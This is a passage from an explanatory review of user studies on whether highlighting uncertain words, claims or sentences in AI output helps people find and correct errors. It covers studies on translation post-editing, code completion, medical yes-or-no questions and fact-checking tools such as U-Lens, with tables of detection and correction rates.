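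The human-derived highlights, like the edits in the coding experiment, show roughly how much a better detector could help, though they are not available in practice.

No display made translators systematically faster, and the effect seemed to depend on the kind of text. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to the same person's speed on later texts without them. With highlights, about two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts, some taking twice as long, and about two-thirds were faster on social media posts, some working three times as fast. The researchers suggest that highlights in medical texts prompted slow terminology checks, while awkward phrases in social media posts were quick to fix.

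To test how thoroughly people checked the translations, researchers planted 13 serious errors in them, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing "no". Because the researchers knew where these errors were, they could count how many each checker missed. That is hard to do with ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of the errors.

| | No highlights | Model uncertainty | Trained | Human-derived |
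|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 100% | 62% | 65% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |

Sarti and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 16 to 20%, but those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected about 40% more of the planted errors. Each percentage is based on only six translators and 13 errors, so one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.

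The model-uncertainty display highlighted every planted error, but translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. One of these errors reversed a finding that there were no significant differences between groups. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected it, compared with two of the six who saw it highlighted. The display also highlighted between 16% and 20% of all the text, so most highlights were on words that needed no change.

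The perfect detection rate may also exaggerate how well model uncertainty finds natural errors. A planted error is a word the model didn't generate, so the model is likely to be uncertain about it, but NLLB's own mistakes include words it rated most likely. Unless planted errors resemble the model's own, they are better suited to comparing checkers than to comparing sources of highlights.

Most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the highlights distracting, and only one of the six who had human-derived highlights said they made editing faster and easier. These opinions are hard to reconcile with the corrections of planted errors. Translators couldn't know which errors they would have missed without the highlights, though they would notice every unnecessary one.

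### Separating good marking from suggestion

People may edit a highlighted word because they see that it is wrong, or because the highlight leads them to assume it is. If they change whatever a tool marks, their edits can make bad highlights look accurate.

Sarti and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call projection. They compared the highlights shown to one group with the edits of translators who had worked on the same text without highlights. The highlights couldn't have influenced those edits, so any overlap shows that the highlights marked text that translators wanted to change anyway.

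Italian translators who worked without highlights edited 18% of the text marked by the human-derived highlights, but only about 6% of text that the researchers selected at random, which is evidence that the highlights were well placed. Translators who saw the highlights edited 37% of the marked text. The difference between 18% and 37% is an estimate of the effect of showing the highlights.

The table shows the results for both languages. The figures for unhighlighted text are calculated from the published ratios between editing inside and outside the highlights.

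| Highlights | Highlighted text edited: hidden | Highlighted text edited: shown | Other text edited: hidden | Other text edited: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, model uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Italian, trained | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, human-derived | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Dutch, trained | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
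| Dutch, human-derived | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |

All the highlights did better than random ones, which would have covered text with an editing rate of 6% in Italian and 16% in Dutch. When they saw the highlights, the Italian translators edited far more, both inside and outside the highlighted text. The Dutch translators edited highlighted text about as often as before and edited less of the other text. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may be partly responsible for the different effects.

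Projection can't show whether the extra edits were improvements. A highlight might lead someone to change a good translation or to notice a mistake they would have missed. To find out, the researchers had other translators mark the remaining errors in a random sample of passages. The table shows the average number of major errors.

| Language | Before editing | No highlights | Model uncertainty | Trained | Human-derived |
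|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 42 | 28 | 6 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |

In Italian, translators who saw human-derived highlights left only 6 major errors, so their additional edits seem to have been worthwhile. Those who saw model-uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without highlights, but their work contained more than twice as many major errors. In Dutch, model-uncertainty highlights had the best result and human-derived highlights the worst. With only three translators per display, differences in their skill could easily outweigh the effect of the highlights.

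In a similar comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked by edit-based highlights, compared with 47% of the same tokens when the highlights were hidden. The highlights therefore marked code that people were likely to change anyway, and showing them made changes more likely.

The probability highlights did neither. Programmers changed 26% of low-probability tokens when the tool highlighted them and 23% when it didn't. Without highlights, they changed 21% of all tokens, so low probability was barely better than chance at identifying code that needed work. The programmers had good reason to ignore the highlights, and their behaviour suggests that people don't automatically change whatever a tool marks.

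### What happens to text without highlights

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of a text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything that isn't highlighted. The three experiments offer only indirect evidence of this. Several programmers said they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was correct, but the edits don't show that programmers neglected unhighlighted code. Based on the published figures, programmers changed about 13% of the tokens outside the edit-based highlights, whether or not those highlights were visible. This is an estimate, because the mix of tasks differed slightly between the groups.

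The Dutch translators' edits are more worrying. With highlights, they edited 6 to 8% of the unmarked text, compared with 11 to 12% when they had no highlights. They may have paid less attention to that text, and they may also have skipped optional style changes, which would save time without doing harm.

The trained highlights missed three of the 13 planted errors in both languages. Translators who saw those highlights corrected these three errors 36% of the time, compared with 39% for translators without highlights. For the other ten errors, the rates were 67% with the trained highlights and 45% without. These averages suggest that translators did little worse on the errors the tool missed than they would have without highlights. Results for single errors varied widely. For example, all six translators without highlights removed an invented addition to one text, but only half of those with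 trained highlights did.

Translators sometimes corrected errors that were not highlighted. The human-derived highlights missed one wrong acronym in both languages, yet translators who saw these highlights corrected it 58% of the time. Translators without highlights never corrected it. A second wrong acronym in the same passage was highlighted in Dutch, which may have led some translators to check both. Other translators said they stopped relying on the highlights after noticing missed errors and went back to checking every sentence.

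### Why the results differ

Low word probability was a useful warning in the search experiment but useless in the coding experiment. One reason is that the search tool coloured only measurements. The likely alternatives to a number are other numbers, so uncertainty about the word is usually uncertainty about the fact, whereas the alternatives to a variable name are mostly other acceptable names. Low-probability numbers in the search experiment were also often wrong by design, while the coding experiment used Codex's probabilities unaltered.

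Better highlights did not always improve checking much. Programmers benefited from edits that amounted to an answer key, but translators corrected 63% of planted errors with human-derived highlights, compared with 60% with automatic ones. Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving the accuracy of highlights may not be enough to make them useful to professionals.

The effort of checking probably matters as well. In the search experiment, a suspicious person could get the right answer by typing one more question. A translator who doubts a medical term has to find a reliable source, then decide whether the existing word is acceptable. A programmer can learn from a test that the code is wrong but not how to fix it. A highlight makes an error easier to locate, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking or fixing it.

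People also differed in how much they checked without help. Professional translators are used to comparing every sentence with the original, so a highlight often points to something they would have read carefully anyway. Most people in the search experiment accepted the first answer unless a colour gave them a reason to doubt it. Someone who has ten minutes to check a long report can't examine every claim, so they may be more like the search users. If so, highlights could help them more than they helped the translators, provided the highlighted claims are quick to verify.

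Whether highlights appear to work can depend on what researchers measure. If Spatharioti and colleagues had recorded only speed, their highlights would have looked harmful, because people who saw colours spent longer on the third pair. The extra time allowed many of them to find the right answer. Ratings of the tool's reliability would not have shown much either, since they did not differ significantly between the three groups. In the translation experiment, people with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, but this did not show in their speed or opinions.

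## Whether finer detail helps: experiments on granularity and checking budgets

The search, coding and translation experiments compared highlights with plain text, but each marked units of only one size, so they can't show whether scores for separate claims help a checker more than scores for sentences or whole answers. A clean test would take one set of claim scores, combine them into scores for larger units, and show both versions in the same colours. For the sentence about Renholm's research, one group would see the whole sentence in red and another only "three expeditions" and "eleven new species". So far, the experiments that varied the size of the unit have also changed other things.

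### Medical questions with three kinds of score

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 US adults, none with a medical job, eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. GPT-4o mini had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

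One group of 48 saw no confidence information. The others saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, about each component of its argument, or about each word.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Components | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
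| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With 384 judgments per group, the experiment could have missed an improvement of about five percentage points, but the results showed no sign of one.

Word-level marks significantly raised agreement with the AI. The increase was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people gained nothing from their extra trust. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure readers about the surrounding text. That is plausible, since models have fairly high confidence in most words of a fluent answer, and a page with only scattered patches of dark red may look sound.

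Scores for components, by contrast, reduced checking. People who saw them clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper also gives this group's click rates as 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average to 32%.

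The component scores may have discouraged web searches mainly where the AI was right, which makes their effect look less harmful. People who saw the scores searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The group without scores searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Still, people in both groups accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, so searching more selectively did not help people catch more errors.

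Searching did not guarantee correct answers to these questions. One participant reported checking information carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

### What changed along with the unit

The three displays differed in more than granularity.

| Unit | Source of the score | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A percentage stated by the model | A bar below the text |
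| Component | Percentages stated by the model, then adjusted | A diagram of arguments for and against the answer |
| Word | Word probabilities | Shades of red, with a threshold the reader could move |

Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that each level needs its own scoring method and display in practice, so a single format would be artificial. That is a fair reason to compare three realistic tools, but if one performs differently, the design can't show whether the size of the unit was responsible.

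The diagram is the clearest example. It divided the answer into short arguments for or against the main claim, so it served as an explanation as well as a set of scores. In the earlier experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, people caught fewer errors when they were given explanations. People might have searched less after reading the diagram even if it had contained no numbers. One participant reported not checking because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

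Finer detail also had little room to help in this task, because participants only had to accept or reject a single yes-or-no answer, and one good score is enough for that. The whole-answer scores were informative. The model's stated uncertainty was 87, 75, 55 and 42% on its four wrong answers, and 52, 21 and 7% on three of the right ones. Someone who rejected every answer with more than 40% uncertainty would have judged six of those seven correctly. That cut-off is easy to pick in hindsight, but people who saw these numbers accepted 55% of the wrong answers, which suggests they made little use of the scores.

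Some participants said they didn't understand where the percentages came from. Others missed clues that were visible without a score. For example, one wrong answer stated that US regulators had approved the drug spironolactone for acne, but its listed sources included one entitled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne".

### Showing the steps behind a verdict

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of an AI system's reasoning people saw, but showed them no confidence scores. Using passages from Wikipedia, 233 people judged ten claims, each combining three smaller facts. They first judged each claim on their own, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims.

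The table shows how often people's final answers were correct. The last two columns are averages of the published results for single claims.

| What people saw or did | All claims | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's final verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Also saw its answer on each fact | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Checked each fact before seeing the AI's answers | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Also rated how useful each passage was | 62% | 74% | 32% |

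People who saw only the AI's verdict were significantly more accurate than any other group, though no more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 70% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers on the separate facts made its wrong verdicts more convincing. When people had been right at first and the AI disagreed, those who saw only the verdict kept their correct answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 47% for those who also saw the answers on separate facts.

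Checking each fact first removed this problem, but people then rejected more good advice. One true claim concerned a Wampanoag chief who had served in the US Navy, and the passages lacked the evidence to settle one of its three facts. Among people who saw only the verdict, 80% judged the claim correctly, compared with 50% of those who checked each fact. Splitting a claim exposes every gap in the evidence, and some people seem to have taken a gap as a sign that the claim was false.

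Among people who checked the facts one by one, the half who judged the facts more accurately also judged 70% of the claims correctly, compared with 58% for the other half. Checking the facts carefully may have helped them judge the claims, or careful people may have done better at both tasks.

Steps helped much more in mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in step-by-step solutions. They detected 73.5% of errors when the solution was ordinary text and 85.6% when it was an interactive graph of steps. They also responded faster with the graph, in 58 seconds instead of 65. The graph changed the layout and added interaction, so the improvement may not have come from the size of the steps. But the contrast with fact-checking makes sense, because a reader can often verify a step of arithmetic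 from the lines before it, whereas a separate fact still needs outside evidence.

### Five checks on each answer

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on a task much closer to the one in the Renholm example. They asked 18 students and other young adults to imagine checking an AI-written text before passing it to a teammate. The texts were biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Participants had to make exactly five checks on each text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model, and then write a note about what they had found.

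Each participant checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens marked phrases, sentences, longer passages and relations between statements, and listed them in order of priority. Clicking on an item opened a card that explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
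|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Minutes per check | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Checks spent on correct content, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked content | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgments. Faster checks account for about four of the six and a half minutes saved, and much of the rest probably came from participants spending less time deciding where to look. One participant said they couldn't find five candidates by intuition when they had the sentence labels.

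The two percentages for judgments describe different material, so the result may be less disappointing than it looks. Nearly all the checks with U-Lens were on errors, while about a third of those with sentence labels were on correct content, where the right verdict was that nothing was wrong. The number of errors people recognised is more relevant to a checker, and the published averages give limits for it.

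These averages seem to cover only 16 of the 18 participants, since an average of 1.75 wasted checks across 18 people would not give a whole number of checks. Together, 16 people made 80 checks with each display. With U-Lens, 78 of the checks were on errors and 58 of the judgments were correct, so people recognised at least 56 errors, or 3.5 each. With sentence labels, only 50 judgments were correct, so people recognised at most 50 errors, or 3.1 each, and probably fewer, since some of those judgments may have been about correct content. U-Lens users therefore seem to have caught more errors with the same number of checks, although they still missed more than a quarter of the errors they checked.

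### Which features made the difference

U-Lens combined smaller units with ranking, explanations and suggested actions, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of finer detail. The simpler display also had only three labels, which left many sentences tied. Participants complained that it marked too many sentences and didn't show which to check first. Ranking whole sentences might have solved that problem without smaller units.

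The scores alone can't explain such a high success rate. On held-out texts, U-Lens's scoring model had an AUROC of 0.726 over all its units and 0.650 for sentences. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for ranked checks, five checks at 0.726 would find about 2.4 errors in a typical test text, rather than nearly five. Participants may have used their own knowledge or the explanations to choose among the listed items. Their texts may also have contained more errors than the test texts.

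The size of the units could also have affected the count of wasted checks. In the test data, 14% of phrases contained an error, compared with 25% of sentences and 47% of longer passages. A check of a long passage is less likely to be wasted because the passage has more places for an error. Mei and colleagues don't report how many checks went to units of each size.

Similar automatic judges also helped produce both the scores and the list of errors. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, used web search to label the examples that trained the scoring model. Automatic graders found errors in the experiment's texts, and GPT-5.4 cross-checked and added to their findings before a researcher verified them. As with the entity probes, the scoring model may have learned to reproduce the judge's tendencies, including its mistakes. Both displays used the same scoring model, but U-Lens users followed its ranking more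 closely, so any mistakes shared by the scores and the error list would have benefited them more.

A November 2026 experiment by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, helps to separate the effects of marks from those of explanations. Twelve people each read 80 AI answers about invented companies and took a short quiz on the facts, with the source documents one click away. The answers contained at most two planted errors. GPT-5 compared each answer with the documents, and the researchers showed its verdicts on suspect sentences in different ways.

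| Display | Correct quiz answers | Source views per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% | – |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% | – |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.3 |
| The same colours with explanations | 86.9% | 9.1 |

Marking the sentences clearly helped. Neither the second colour nor the explanations clearly helped further, though with only 12 people the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. There was weak evidence that they opened the sources less often when they had explanations. If the same holds for U-Lens, its marks and ranking probably contributed more than its written explanations.

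These marks were much more accurate than most confidence scores because GPT-5 could read the documents that settled each question. Across all 100 answers, it marked all 104 sentences that were contradicted or unsupported according to the researchers' labels, and only 19 of the other 501. In a later test, Kamei and colleagues reversed some of the labels. People correctly answered 79% of quiz questions about those answers, compared with 90% for answers with normal labels. The two sets contained different answers, so some of the gap may be due to one set being harder, but the misleading marks probably did harm.

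The cleanest comparison of unit sizes used a language model in place of a human checker. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) gave a model its own text and a list of suspected errors to correct. The share of factual sentences was 23% without a list, 25% when suspect sentences were flagged, and 31% when specific facts were flagged. Specific flags therefore carry more usable information. But a model doesn't tire of reading marks or find them distracting, as several people in the medical experiment did. After correction, 64% of the sentences were still wrong.

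### Fewer checks, better aimed

The results from U-Lens and the medical questions seem to conflict, but the two experiments measured different parts of the same process. The number of errors a person catches is

errors caught = checks made × share of checks that land on errors × share of those errors recognised

Mei and colleagues fixed the number of checks at five, so their tool could improve only what people chose to check and how they interpreted the results. Villavicencio and colleagues let participants decide whether to check, and those who saw scores for components looked for outside evidence less often. A single display could help people choose and interpret checks while also leading them to check less often.

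Whether finer detail would then help depends on whether it improves the aim of checks more than it reduces their number. In the U-Lens experiment, the share of checks that landed on errors rose from 65% to about 97%, a relative increase of about half. In the medical experiment, component scores cut web searches by 28% and link clicks by 43%. If one tool had both effects, multiplying them gives 0.86 to 1.08 times as many checks on errors as before, which is roughly no change. The tasks were too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows how better aim could fail to produce more corrections.

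The value of a detailed display therefore depends on the setting. An editor who must verify five statements in every report can use the display to choose them better, and can't skip the checks because of it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has no quota and may treat the display as a substitute for checking. A tool for that reader could ask for a minimum number of checks, although neither experiment tested this.

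### Attention to unmarked text

Targeting checks more precisely has a drawback if people stop reading everything else, which several U-Lens users said had happened to them. One admitted not reading the unmarked content very carefully. Another said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 users worried that moving from mark to mark had broken up their reading of the text.

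Another participant instead spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages, which cancelled some of the time saved. Thirteen said that U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. These accounts are recollections, and Mei and colleagues did not count how many unmarked errors people missed with each display. The Dutch translators' lighter editing of unmarked text is more direct evidence of neglect, though not conclusive.

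*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Twenty-two people checked an article about the film industry against a dataset, using a tool that could mark claims for them. Fifteen started from the tool's marks, but most of them then looked for other claims themselves. The other seven began by searching the text themselves. Participants highlighted 161 claims, 73 of which they added by hand, and only two people limited their investigation to claims the tool had found.

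Several features of that study probably encouraged wider reading. The marks showed which statements could be checked, not which were likely to be wrong, so the lack of a mark did not suggest that a statement was safe. Participants had half an hour for one article and explained their thinking aloud. Most were experienced with data. The study had no comparison group without marks. People who can make only five checks and have a ranked list of doubtful claims have less reason to look beyond the list.

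It is also unclear whether specialists would make better use of finer detail. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, and participants in the U-Lens experiment knew little about the subjects of their texts. A specialist might quickly dismiss false alarms, or might gain little from the marks because they already know where errors usually occur.

Specialists need help finding errors in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the false statements and a similar share of the omissions. Marking finer units might help them catch false statements, but not omissions such as a missing drug warning, because there is no text to mark.
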